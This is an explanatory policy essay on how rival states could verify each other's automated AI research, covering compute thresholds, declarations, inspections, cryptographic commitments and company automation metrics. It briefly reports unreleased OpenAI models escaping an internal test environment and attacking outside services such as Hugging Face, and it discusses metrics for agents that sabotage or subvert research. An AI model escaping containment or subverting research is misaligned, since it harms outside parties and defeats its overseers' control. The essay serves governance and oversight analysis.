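# Verifying AI research automation between rival states

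## Automated AI research and the problem of checking a rival

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development, from writing code to choosing what to study, with decreasing human involvement. Verification is how one party gains confidence that another's claims about its conduct are true. Public debate linked the two in July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for pacing automated AI development across countries. A state that agrees to such pacing will want to know whether its rival is complying. Even without an agreement, a state may want to know how far its rival's laboratories have progressed. In both cases, most of the evidence is in data centers full of AI chips, the processors companies use to build and run their models, and the owners have good reasons to keep outsiders out.

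### How a laboratory makes a better model

A frontier laboratory, which builds the most capable general-purpose models, relies mainly on staff and chips. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the staff's work between two roles. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing time. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, look for efficiency gains and assemble datasets. The roles overlap, and there is little data on how the work is divided in practice.

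A hypothetical laboratory has 100,000 AI chips. Of these, 40,000 serve customers, 25,000 do large training runs, 20,000 run experiments, 10,000 run internal research agents and 5,000 are idle. A scientist there suspects that a different mix of training data would give the same capability with less computation. An engineer codes the change, and together they train a batch of small models on a few hundred of the experiment chips, some with the old mix and some with the new. Many ideas fail at this stage, or work in small models but lose their benefit in larger ones. An idea that survives several rounds of testing goes into the next large run on the 25,000 training chips. Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is running the finished model to produce output, which is what the 40,000 customer chips do.

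Large training runs may be a small part of the effort to develop AI, though they get the most attention. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of released models.

Agents now do some of the research that people used to do. An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps to open files, write and test code, start experiments on other chips and read the results. Running an agent is still inference, even though its output is research. Toner and colleagues rank the tasks from engineering at the bottom, through conducting experiments and ideation, to strategy and leadership at the top. Companies began by automating engineering. One workshop participant from a frontier company described generating around a thousand practice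 environments for training future models, far more than he could have built by hand. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that people at the company used to drive every step of development and now delegate a growing share, though no system yet designs its own successor unaided.

The upper rungs matter so much because an agent can write a candidate change quickly, but testing it may take anything from hours to decades of chip time. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) argues that agents can propose far more changes than anyone has the chips to test, so progress depends mainly on which ideas are chosen for testing.

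Two case studies and one company experiment leave it unclear whether agents choose well. In the case studies, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 received a computing budget, a deadline and research questions on which the human work was still unpublished. At the deadline, the agents submitted drafts that they themselves graded a "Weak Reject", along with a list of what they would do with more time, and the experimenters gave them another 24 hours. The company experiment, cited by the American think tank IFP, had a more favourable result. Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement on an open problem in AI safety, while two human researchers with similar time achieved 23%.

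It is also unclear how much automation would speed up research. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about bottlenecks, if agents take over a share *p* of the work and do it *s* times as fast, the whole process runs 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. If agents do four fifths of the work twenty times as fast, research speeds up about fourfold. Even infinitely fast agents could not speed it up more than fivefold while people still do the last fifth at the old pace. Some experts at the Georgetown workshop expected some human work to remain as a bottleneck. Others expected agents to take over that work too, with each improvement speeding up the next until people take almost no part in the process and understand little of it. Capabilities could also level off while automation spreads, if extra research effort yields too little progress.

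### Why a rival state would care

The workshop's participants did not agree on which of these courses is likely, but they broadly agreed that runaway acceleration is possible and worth preparing for, and that it may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. The worst feature for a foreign government is that it could happen out of sight. Companies often use a new model in their own research before they release it (internal deployment), and a company whose advantage lies in automated research has a motive to delay releasing its best model. A state that watched only released products might see very little until the effects arrived all at once.

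Those effects could be deliberate or accidental. IFP's analysts worry that a widening gap between internal and public models would give the internal models' owner a large advantage in fields such as cyber operations. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models accidentally broke out of an internal test environment and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If a company's models improve faster than its means of controlling them, other countries are also exposed to the accidents.

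A government that cannot tell how far its rival has got may assume the worst and speed up its own work, which then confirms the rival's fears. For this reason, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests that trusted ways of checking claims could slow an AI arms race. On that view, verification also benefits the state being inspected, because it can prove that it is holding back if it really is.

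### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatories when Zvi reprinted it with commentary in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and IFP later put the number above 1,300. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone can understand or control them. They say society may need the option to buy time, but competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but do not ask anyone to slow down now.

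Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. About 10% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's, according to a rough count that Zvi reproduces, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn. The support was therefore more senior than broad. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thought the wording far too soft, while other critics saw the beginnings of international tyranny in it. IFP objects that "pacing" could mean many things. Its analysts propose setting thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research and, if a company crosses one, steering chips and staff towards safety work or towards spreading existing capabilities.

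The letter shifted the target of verification from AI models to the research that produces them. US policy that summer applied to models at or near release. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls had taken two Anthropic models offline for several weeks and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of another model. Automated research happens before release, and some of its products may never be released. A government that wants to pace this research has to look inside laboratories, including foreign ones if the pacing is to be international.

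*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) had already laid out six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI development and deployment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that states could verify many possible agreements without speculative technology, though some would need heavy investment in new equipment. By the time of the letter, engineers were also building pilots. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed* describes the firm's own trial system on a single rack, far short of 100,000 chips. It also describes another firm's test site, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the failures. Diplomacy was at a similarly early stage. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed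 on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a US-China dialogue was to cover model testing and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents.

### Warning, compliance and threat

How strong the evidence must be depends on how a government plans to use it. For warning, which requires the least, weak evidence now is more useful than proof a year later. A government that learns early of a rival's progress can strengthen its cyber defences, speed up its own work or propose talks. It does not need to show that anyone broke a rule or convince a third party, and it can keep its sources secret. A false alarm wastes money and perhaps raises tension.

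Treaty compliance requires a rule with a definite limit, such as a cap of 10,000 chips for research agents. The verifying state must be able to present its evidence to the other parties. If its only evidence is an intercept it cannot risk revealing, the accused state can simply deny the charge. An innocent state also needs a way to clear itself, which warning does not have to provide.

A deterrent threat is harder still. A state announces that it will answer a certain step with sanctions, sabotage or force. The threat works only if the rival believes that the step would be detected in time for the answer to matter, and that it will not be punished if it refrains. Evidence that often raises false alarms undermines the second belief, since a state that expects punishment either way has no reason to hold back. The time available to respond can also shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026)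 models a pause between two powers in which each might advance in secret. As computing power grows during the pause, a cheating state needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, which leaves the other side less time to respond.

A hypothetical example shows how much these standards differ. Suppose analysts put the chance that a rival laboratory has handed most of its research to agents at 10%. They then see an odd pattern of power use that appears in 80% of laboratories that have done so and 10% of those that have not. The probability rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. That is ample for a warning, but a formal accusation would be about as likely to be wrong as right, and sabotage would be reckless. A second sign of the same quality raises the probability to about 88% and a third to about 98%, but only if the signs are independent, so that whatever misleads the analysts about one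 does not mislead them about the others. This is why designers of verification regimes prefer several layers of different kinds.

IFP's recommendations serve more than one of these uses. Its analysts want US intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring foreign computing without consent, which would help with warning. They also want an industry consortium and a fully verifiable data centre, which would be useful mainly if a rival agrees to be checked.

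### The two checks

An agreed regime usually starts with a declaration, in which the inspected state formally lists its facilities and chips and says what it uses them for. Under New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, each side gave the other updated figures on its missiles, bombers and warheads twice a year. In a mutual agreement like this, each state is both the inspected state and the verifying state.

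Every verification regime needs to check both that declared uses match their descriptions and that no large use goes undeclared. Nuclear inspectors learned the importance of the second check in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when they uncovered a secret enrichment programme they had seen little sign of at the declared sites.

In the invented laboratory, the first check is whether the 40,000 chips listed as serving customers really do so. If inspectors could count chips perfectly but couldn't see what they were used for, the company could turn all 40,000 over to research agents and have five times as many chips on that work as it declared. The second is whether the 100,000 declared chips are all the company has. If inspectors watched every declared chip without error but never looked elsewhere, another 10,000 in an unlisted building would double the agent workforce unnoticed. Doing one check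 well therefore cannot make up for not doing the other. "Large" also has to be defined by a number, because no regime will find every chip, and that number has to come from an estimate of how much hidden research would be enough to matter.

Both checks rely on chips for reasons that the UN Scientific Advisory Board sets out. Frontier AI requires chips, which sit in large installations that are comparatively easy to detect. Others can count and withhold them, and few firms make or own the best ones; TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced. Algorithms have none of these properties, since anyone who has one can copy it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) applies the same reasoning to research, because testing new ideas takes computing power, and includes the coming automation of research among the things a verifier must account for. Automation may even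 help verifiers in one respect, because an AI agent's work uses measurable electricity, unlike a scientist's thinking.

Neither check can begin until someone turns a political aim into a claim that is plainly true or false. "Pace automated research" is not such a claim. Amodo's examples come closer: that certain chips run only inference and no training, or that the model doing internal research is a particular one that has passed agreed tests. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats this translation as a separate task and distinguishes three complementary ways to check the resulting claims, through oversight, proof and infrastructure.

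### Looking inside, and looking from above

Arms control has long used two methods to test a state's declarations, on-site inspection and national technical means. In on-site inspection, the verifying state sends its own people to the site. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors kept a permanent watch at the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. National technical means are a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote collection. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means.

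Inspectors can examine a declared data center closely, but they will not find an undeclared one elsewhere. Satellite images can show a large new building with heavy cooling equipment, but not what the chips inside are computing.

Inspection can expose the host's secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board discusses this as a trade-off between transparency and security, because even basic facts such as location and computing capacity can reveal strategic information. The usual compromise is managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, for example, lets a state shroud sensitive equipment and log off its computers before inspectors enter on a challenge inspection. Such a compromise is harder to reach for AI than for missiles, because a trained model is a file and anyone who copies it has the complete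 product.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A partial solution may be to let inspectors check facts about data they never see. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong argues that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's parameters or data. The simplest tools of this kind are hashes, commitments and digital signatures.

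A hash function turns any data, whether one word or a year of records, into a short string of fixed length. The widely used function SHA-256 gives 64 characters, which begin 2cf24dba for the word "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". The same input always gives the same hash, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash.

A commitment uses the hash to fix a figure now and reveal it later. On Monday the laboratory writes the line "research agents: 10,000 chips", adds a long random number, hashes the two together and gives the hash to the inspectors, who learn nothing from it. On Friday the inspectors ask for Monday's figure. The laboratory shows them the line and the random number, and they compute the hash themselves and find that it matches the one they were given. If someone had changed 10,000 to 6,000 in the meantime,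 the hashes would not match. Without the random number, the inspectors could work out the figure from Monday's hash by hashing every possible count from 0 to 100,000 on an ordinary laptop and seeing which one matched.

A digital signature shows who issued a message. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public one. The signer uses the private key to sign the message, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed it and that nobody has altered it since. If the laboratory signs Monday's hash, it cannot claim on Friday that it handed over a different one.

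A laboratory can hash and sign a false figure as easily as a true one, so the inspectors still need something to compare it with, such as a power reading or a visit to the hall. But the laboratory has to commit to its figures on Monday, before it knows which day, hall or job the inspectors will ask about.

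## Why limits on training compute miss automated research

A laboratory's commitment is only as useful as the figure it commits to. Most existing rules use the number of operations (single additions or multiplications) in a training run, which regulators compare with a fixed threshold. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets the threshold at 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Toner and colleagues observed in January 2026 that the first transparency laws for frontier AI do not focus on signs of research automation.

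An inspector can calculate the total from the model or from the chips, and with both figures can check one against the other. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens of data therefore needs about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below California's threshold. If each of the invented laboratory's 25,000 training chips can do 10^15 operations a second and averages 40% of that, together they do 10^19 a second and pass 10^26 after about 116 days.

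There are good reasons to count training runs, but the practice works less well when a government wants to limit research. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) defends it for the near term because a large run needs chips, power and coordination, and can leave evidence before the model is finished. MIRI's *Summary*, a digest of verification work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes training compute as a "useful, though imperfect, proxy" for what a model can do, since the most capable models tend to have the largest runs.

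### A year of uncounted work

The laboratory's 10,000 agent chips do only inference, so their work belongs to no training run. At the same speed and the same 40% use, they perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10^26 operations a year.

A training run that used this much compute would exceed the limit, but none of this compute counts as training. The laboratory could double the number of chips running agents without changing the total for any training run.

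The number of agents these chips can support depends on how fast each chip produces tokens and how fast each agent uses them:

agents = chips × tokens per second per chip / tokens per second per agent.

In early 2025, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported that about 1,800 Nvidia H800 chips serving its models generated 168 billion tokens in one day, or a little over 1,000 per chip per second. The H800 is roughly as fast as the chips in the example. At that rate, 10,000 such chips support about 200,000 agents, each using 50 tokens a second. A frontier laboratory's best model may need much more computation to run, and research agents reread long files as they work. If these demands cut the output per chip to a tenth, the same chips support about 20,000 agents. They can support more if some agents are waiting for experiments, because a waiting agent uses almost no computation.

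Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Bloomberg's report, Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives the figure as "over 30,000". Neither report gives the number of chips or tokens per agent. On the assumptions above, 30,000 agents would need between 1,500 and 15,000 chips, so even an honest count of agents gives only a rough idea of the computing power they use. Mint also reports more than a billion agent decisions in August, or about one every 80 seconds per agent if those 30,000 agents made them all.

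### Small runs, shared chips and better algorithms

Experiments involve training, but each one can be tiny. A test on 200 chips for a day takes about 7 × 10^21 operations, some 14,000 times less than the 10^26 threshold. The laboratory's 20,000 experiment chips could run a hundred of these tests at once and 36,500 in a year, for a total of 2.5 × 10^26 operations, without any single run coming near the threshold. A much lower threshold would not necessarily help. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) requires approval and monitoring from 10^22 operations, and the 200-chip test falls below even that. Daley asks how a treaty should add up a single run that a company has spread over several sites. Experiments raise a different problem because they really are separate runs, so only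 a rule that limited their combined compute would catch them.

When the laboratory moves a thousand chips from serving customers to running internal agents, it starts no training run and has nothing new to report. MIRI points out that most chips used to run AI can also train it, so a state that claims to be doing only inference needs some way to prove it. But even complete proof would not limit the agents under a training threshold, because running them is also inference.

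Reinforcement learning makes it unclear which computation counts as part of a training run. The model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the laboratory adjusts the model's parameters to make the better ones more likely. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, while training on it takes roughly six. Suppose the model makes ten attempts of equal length and the laboratory trains only on the best. Generation then takes roughly 20 operations for every 6 used in training, so inference makes up about 77% of the computation. California's law includes reinforcement learning in a run's total, but a regulator still has to decide whether to count all ten attempts or only the training on the best one.

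Agents' ordinary work makes it harder to decide which computation to count. A laboratory may save what its research agents write in January and train a new model on the best of it in March. If the rule counts January's computation, that work can push a training run over the limit months later, and the same reasoning would also count customer conversations that the company later trains on. If the rule excludes January's computation, the total omits much of the computation that went into the new model.

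The growing use of inference also weakens the link between the size of a training run and a model's capability. Daley notes that a model can gain new abilities by reasoning for longer, with no new training run. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures, while the fourth showed no acceleration. Companies began using more inference and more reinforcement learning at about the same time, so the data do not show how much each contributed.

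Better algorithms make a compute threshold less effective over time. Suppose a certain level of capability takes 2.4 × 10^26 operations today and the research agents find changes that save two thirds of them. The laboratory can now reach the same level with 8 × 10^25 operations and stay within the rule. Daley distinguishes this from cheating, because the run is fully compliant but still produces what the threshold was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues expect the problem and would restrict research into algorithms as well as training. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would cover more runs that pose no concern, and they would need to know how far algorithms had improved inside a laboratory that has strong reasons not to tell them. Automated research makes the problem worse, since finding such savings is part of the agents' job.

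### A test case at Anthropic

Some evidence suggests that research can speed up without a matching change in training compute. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks studying how far AI had accelerated Anthropic's work. According to passages quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the models' benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and thought that AI assistance probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026.

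Training compute may have kept growing at its old rate throughout, so an official who followed only the size of training runs could have seen the usual trend while progress nearly doubled. This comes close to directly demonstrating the threshold's weakness, but outsiders cannot check much of it. The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. The benchmark scores also come from Anthropic's own version of an Epoch AI index.

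The same investigation also gave one reason to count training runs. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models behind the acceleration were unreleased, and that three of them finished training between July and October 2026. A rule that applies only at release would have missed all three, while a training threshold would have covered any that were large enough, whether or not the company planned to sell them.

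### Research still needs chips

The strongest case for compute limits is that agents, like people, still need chips to test their ideas and to train the next large model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes the argument with a simple equation taken from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

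Labour here includes people and agents. If it grows tenfold while the computing power for experiments stays the same, progress speeds up about 3.5 times. If labour and computing power both grow tenfold, progress speeds up tenfold. Tadepalli argues that once AI had made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more computing power to match. After allowing for this, he estimates AI's share of the acceleration at below 50%, compared with the 80% figure he attributes to METR's report. He concludes that the case for restricting research compute is stronger than it looked.

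Staff surveys offer weak evidence of a bottleneck. The Indian Express reports that employees using Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI. The company's models were improving only about twice as fast. Waiting for experiments could explain part of the gap, but so could overenthusiastic answers to the surveys, which were informal Slack polls.

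Estimates of how severe the compute bottleneck is differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making research labour about five times faster would double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's estimate implies that labour would have to be something like forty times faster to have the same effect. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power for experiments would significantly hold Anthropic back over the following 12 months, although its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

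METR's finding and Tadepalli's argument are compatible. A company may never run short of chips while it keeps adding them, yet slow down sharply if a treaty stops the supply. By his equation, a treaty that limited only the computing power for experiments would have to cut it by 94% to cancel out a tenfold increase in labour. A smaller cut would do if it also reduced the number of agents, because they run on chips as well. If agents supplied all the labour, halving both their chips and the experiment chips would halve the rate of progress.

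A limit on chips would still become less effective over time. Better algorithms let the same hardware support more agents and experiments, just as they let a smaller training run produce a better model. Total compute does limit what agents can do in a given year, but someone would have to keep revising the limit on chips.

### What a wider cap would cost

The simplest fix is to cap all computing power, whatever its use. Inspectors would then need to count chips but not know what the chips were used for. But a cap at the invented laboratory's present size of 100,000 chips would do little to limit research, because the laboratory could still move its 40,000 customer chips to research. Research now uses 55,000 chips for training, experiments and agents, and only a total cap of 55,000 would guarantee that it never uses more. Each chip used to serve customers would then leave one fewer for research.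 A company that cared most about its next model would therefore have a reason to stop serving the public and keep its AI for itself, which is the outcome that worries foreign governments most.

A cap on total compute low enough to restrain research would do a lot of harm even if the company behaved well, because it would take computing power from hospitals, banks and software firms that have nothing to do with building AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a May 2026 finding that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

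Capping only internal inference seems much less disruptive, since it affects just 10,000 of the 100,000 chips and leaves customers with their full service. It would also slow research less. Suppose agents do all the research labour and the cap halves their chips to 5,000. If the laboratory gives the other 5,000 to experiments, Tadepalli's equation implies that progress slows by only about a quarter. The cap might also slow work that the other side wants to continue, such as safety research. Mint reported that safety work used about 12% of Anthropic's computing power for AI-driven research in a sample week in July 2026. A treaty could exempt safety research, but inspectors would then have to distinguish it from other research, which often uses the same experiments.

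The larger problem with a cap on internal inference is verifying it. Customers use coding agents too, and an agent fixing software for a bank does much the same kind of computation as one fixing the laboratory's training code. The two jobs differ in who asked for the work and what they will do with it. Verifying the cap therefore requires records of users and purposes, which are not needed to count chips.

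A cap on total research compute, which Tadepalli's argument favours, falls between these two. In the example it would cover the 55,000 chips used for training, experiments and agents, and the laboratory could divide them among those uses as it liked. Inspectors would not have to decide whether an attempt in reinforcement learning was training or inference, or add up thousands of small runs, because all of it would count towards the same cap. They would still have to check which chips were used for research and which for customer service, and a chip can be switched between the two in minutes. They would also learn more about the laboratory than they would under a training threshold. Daley warns that even a series of totals may show an adversary the timing of a laboratory's experiments, so the inspected state would have its own reasons to argue over how often it reports and in how much detail.

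## Deciding what a state must declare

A government can check a cap on research computing only if its rival has stated how many chips do research and both governments define "research" the same way. Each entry in a declaration therefore needs a number, a period and a definition. "Internal research agents used 10,000 chips on average in April" is specific enough to check, whereas "Agents help with our coding" is too vague. If the April figure were false, related figures, such as the number of tokens the agents produced, might look wrong too.

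### Fourteen possible measures

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for companies and governments to track. The metrics were not designed for a treaty, and the paper acknowledges that companies would collect most of the figures themselves and might understate automation for fear of government intervention.

Five of the metrics come from experiments on models. Evaluators can set a model research tasks, such as reproducing a published paper or picking the better of two ideas, and compare its results with those of people working with and without AI. They can also test whether a company's monitoring catches a model told to sabotage research, and measure how inclined models are to misbehave and how much less computation it takes to reach a given test score than a year earlier. Scores on research tasks are the main leading indicator, because a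 model must be able to do a job before a company can give it that job. They are also the easiest to check, since any outsider with access to the model can rerun the test. But the inspected state would have to hand over its best internal model, and a high score shows only what that model could do. Most current tests cover software engineering, and few cover choosing what to study.

Two more metrics rely on asking staff. Researchers would estimate how much time AI saves them and record how far it shaped major decisions, for example whether it wrote a recommendation that managers adopted almost unchanged. These questions come closer than any test to measuring AI's influence on the choice of research direction, but the answers are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that it provided little information about the level of risk,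 partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. People also misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. A foreign inspector would also have to rely on answers from people who all work for the party under inspection.

Three operational metrics come from records of daily work. Software could classify what is on researchers' screens and add up the hours they spend writing code, directing agents and reviewing the results. A company could also track how often agents' work has defects and how often agents try to subvert the research. All three metrics describe automation that has already happened, and an outsider could check them only by examining the underlying records. A low count of subversion attempts may mean that the agents behaved well or that the company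 failed to detect their attempts.

The four organisational metrics look most like entries in an arms control declaration. They are the number of researchers, the division of computing power among uses, computing's share of research spending, and the list of actions that agents may take without human approval. Personnel, finance and computing departments already hold most of this information, and an inspector could check some of it against payrolls, accounts and the chips themselves. Most of these figures also lag behind automation, but the list of permitted actions usually doesn't, because a company tends to grant a permission before an agent uses it.

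Each organisational figure can move for reasons unrelated to automation. If a laboratory spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on everything else, computing's share is 75%. A one-third rise in the price of computing would raise that share to 80% without changing who does the research. Headcount can even rise as automation advances, because people become more valuable while they do the work that agents cannot. Chan and colleagues rate the division of computing power as fairly easy to collect but highly sensitive, since it reveals a company's resources and how productively it uses them.

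They also warn that the last steps of automation could matter most and barely show in the figures. By Amdahl's law, if agents work twenty times as fast as people, raising their share of the work from 60% to 65% speeds up research by about 12%, while raising it from 95% to 100% nearly doubles the speed. A declaration should therefore list the tasks that people still do, because one overall percentage could hide the change that a rival most needs to know about.

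### Who designed the experiment?

IFP's August 2026 report adds some entries more closely tied to the research itself. It recommends that companies disclose their models' general capabilities, capabilities relevant to AI research, their own use of automation, their risk management and incidents, and the documents that set out how their models should behave. The material useful for a treaty is mostly about the company's own automation. It includes the gap between internal and public models, how often people review delegated work, and how computing power is divided among initial training, reinforcement learning, other later training, research that involves no training, and commercial inference.

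IFP also asks for the ratio of computing power used for AI-designed experiments to that used for human-designed ones. This entry is promising because, unlike a count of agents, it bears on who chooses what to test. Suppose the invented laboratory runs 3,000 experiments in April on its 20,000 experiment chips. Agents design 2,700 of them, which together use an average of 12,000 chips, and people design 300 larger ones, which use the other 8,000. Agents account for 90% of the experiments but 60% of the computing power. A declaration needs both figures, since a laboratory could make either one look small by changing the size of its experiments.

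"AI-designed" is harder to define. A scientist may ask whether a new mix of training data would help, and an agent may turn the question into fifty experiments, run them and drop the failures. The agent would then have made almost every choice about what to run on the chips, even though the idea came from the scientist. The simplest rule would count an experiment as human-designed only if a named person approved it before it started. Chan and colleagues point out that approval can be a formality, but the number of approvals gives some indication of how carefully people looked. A manager who approved all 90 experiments that agents design on an average day would have about five minutes for each in an eight-hour shift.

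IFP wants companies to publish most of these figures voluntarily and opposes a legal requirement. Its analysts think the commercial and geopolitical risks of publishing are manageable, partly because the leading American and Chinese companies probably already understand the general technical trends. Voluntary publication may be enough for public debate, but it is a poor basis for a treaty because a company can stop publishing when the numbers become awkward.

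### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers AI's role in research, the oversight of agents and how computing power is allocated. Its best-known figure is the share of the company's AI research and development that its Claude models "led", which was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March.

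The scale comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, called "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher and none was at AL5. A modest improvement that moved many tasks from AL3 to AL4 at once could therefore cause a jump in the AL4 figure.

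IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at several tiers of detail, 378 of them at the finest. Claude then researched how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in using AI to judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

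An inspector could check the rating by having independent reviewers rate a random 400 of the 15,000 tasks. If they put 26% at AL4, their margin of error would be about four percentage points. This check would reveal biased ratings, but not whether the records themselves were biased. The result would also depend on how tasks are weighted. Agents might lead a quarter of all kinds of task while those tasks took up only a tenth of the staff's time.

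OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not specify a required success rate or how much help the system may have. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

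OpenAI also reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, counting eight hours as a workday. On that measure, agents supplied about 76% of all working hours. OpenAI's 76% and Anthropic's 26% could describe the same laboratory, because OpenAI counted working time regardless of what agents achieved in it, while Anthropic rated how independently AI could do each kind of task. Anthropic's own figures also differ widely. It reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, well before its index reached 26%.

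Even a count of agents may not be comparable between companies. Anthropic's 30,000 simultaneous agents, if they run around the clock, amount to 90,000 eight-hour workdays each day. At OpenAI's ratio, that would correspond to about 29,000 human researchers, far more than Anthropic employs. Anthropic may use agents much more heavily, or the companies may differ on what they count as an agent and whether an agent waiting for an experiment counts as working. Epoch AI has proposed a common list of research tasks for classifying usage records, and OpenAI used it to sort its agents' output. A treaty would also have to specify the unit for measuring each task.

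OpenAI's figures also show that a limit on one model can do little to slow research as a whole. In August, the company placed extra security restrictions on work with Astra, its most capable model. Over the next week, in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the fall, which implies that the total dropped by only about 2%. A declaration that covered only the restricted model would have suggested a sharp slowdown.

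Outside evaluators could make such figures more credible. Anthropic plans to give several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams and have them monitor these metrics. METR's October assessment of the company is a partial precedent, because METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether the conclusions depended on it. Anthropic said it removed this evidence to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. A rival state's inspectors would want much of the same evidence, so states negotiating a treaty might have to settle for evaluators who see the details but report only whether an entry is correct.

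### What companies must tell their own governments

A state can reliably declare only what its companies must tell it, and existing law requires them to report little about research automation. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examined the American and European rules as of January 2026. California's SB 53 took effect that month. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq, a legal news site.

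The two state laws treat internal use almost the same way. Large developers must explain how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and send the state a confidential summary of those assessments every quarter. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California also protects some whistleblowers. But IFP notes that neither law requires disclosures specific to automated research, and that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident in which its models attacked Hugging Face.

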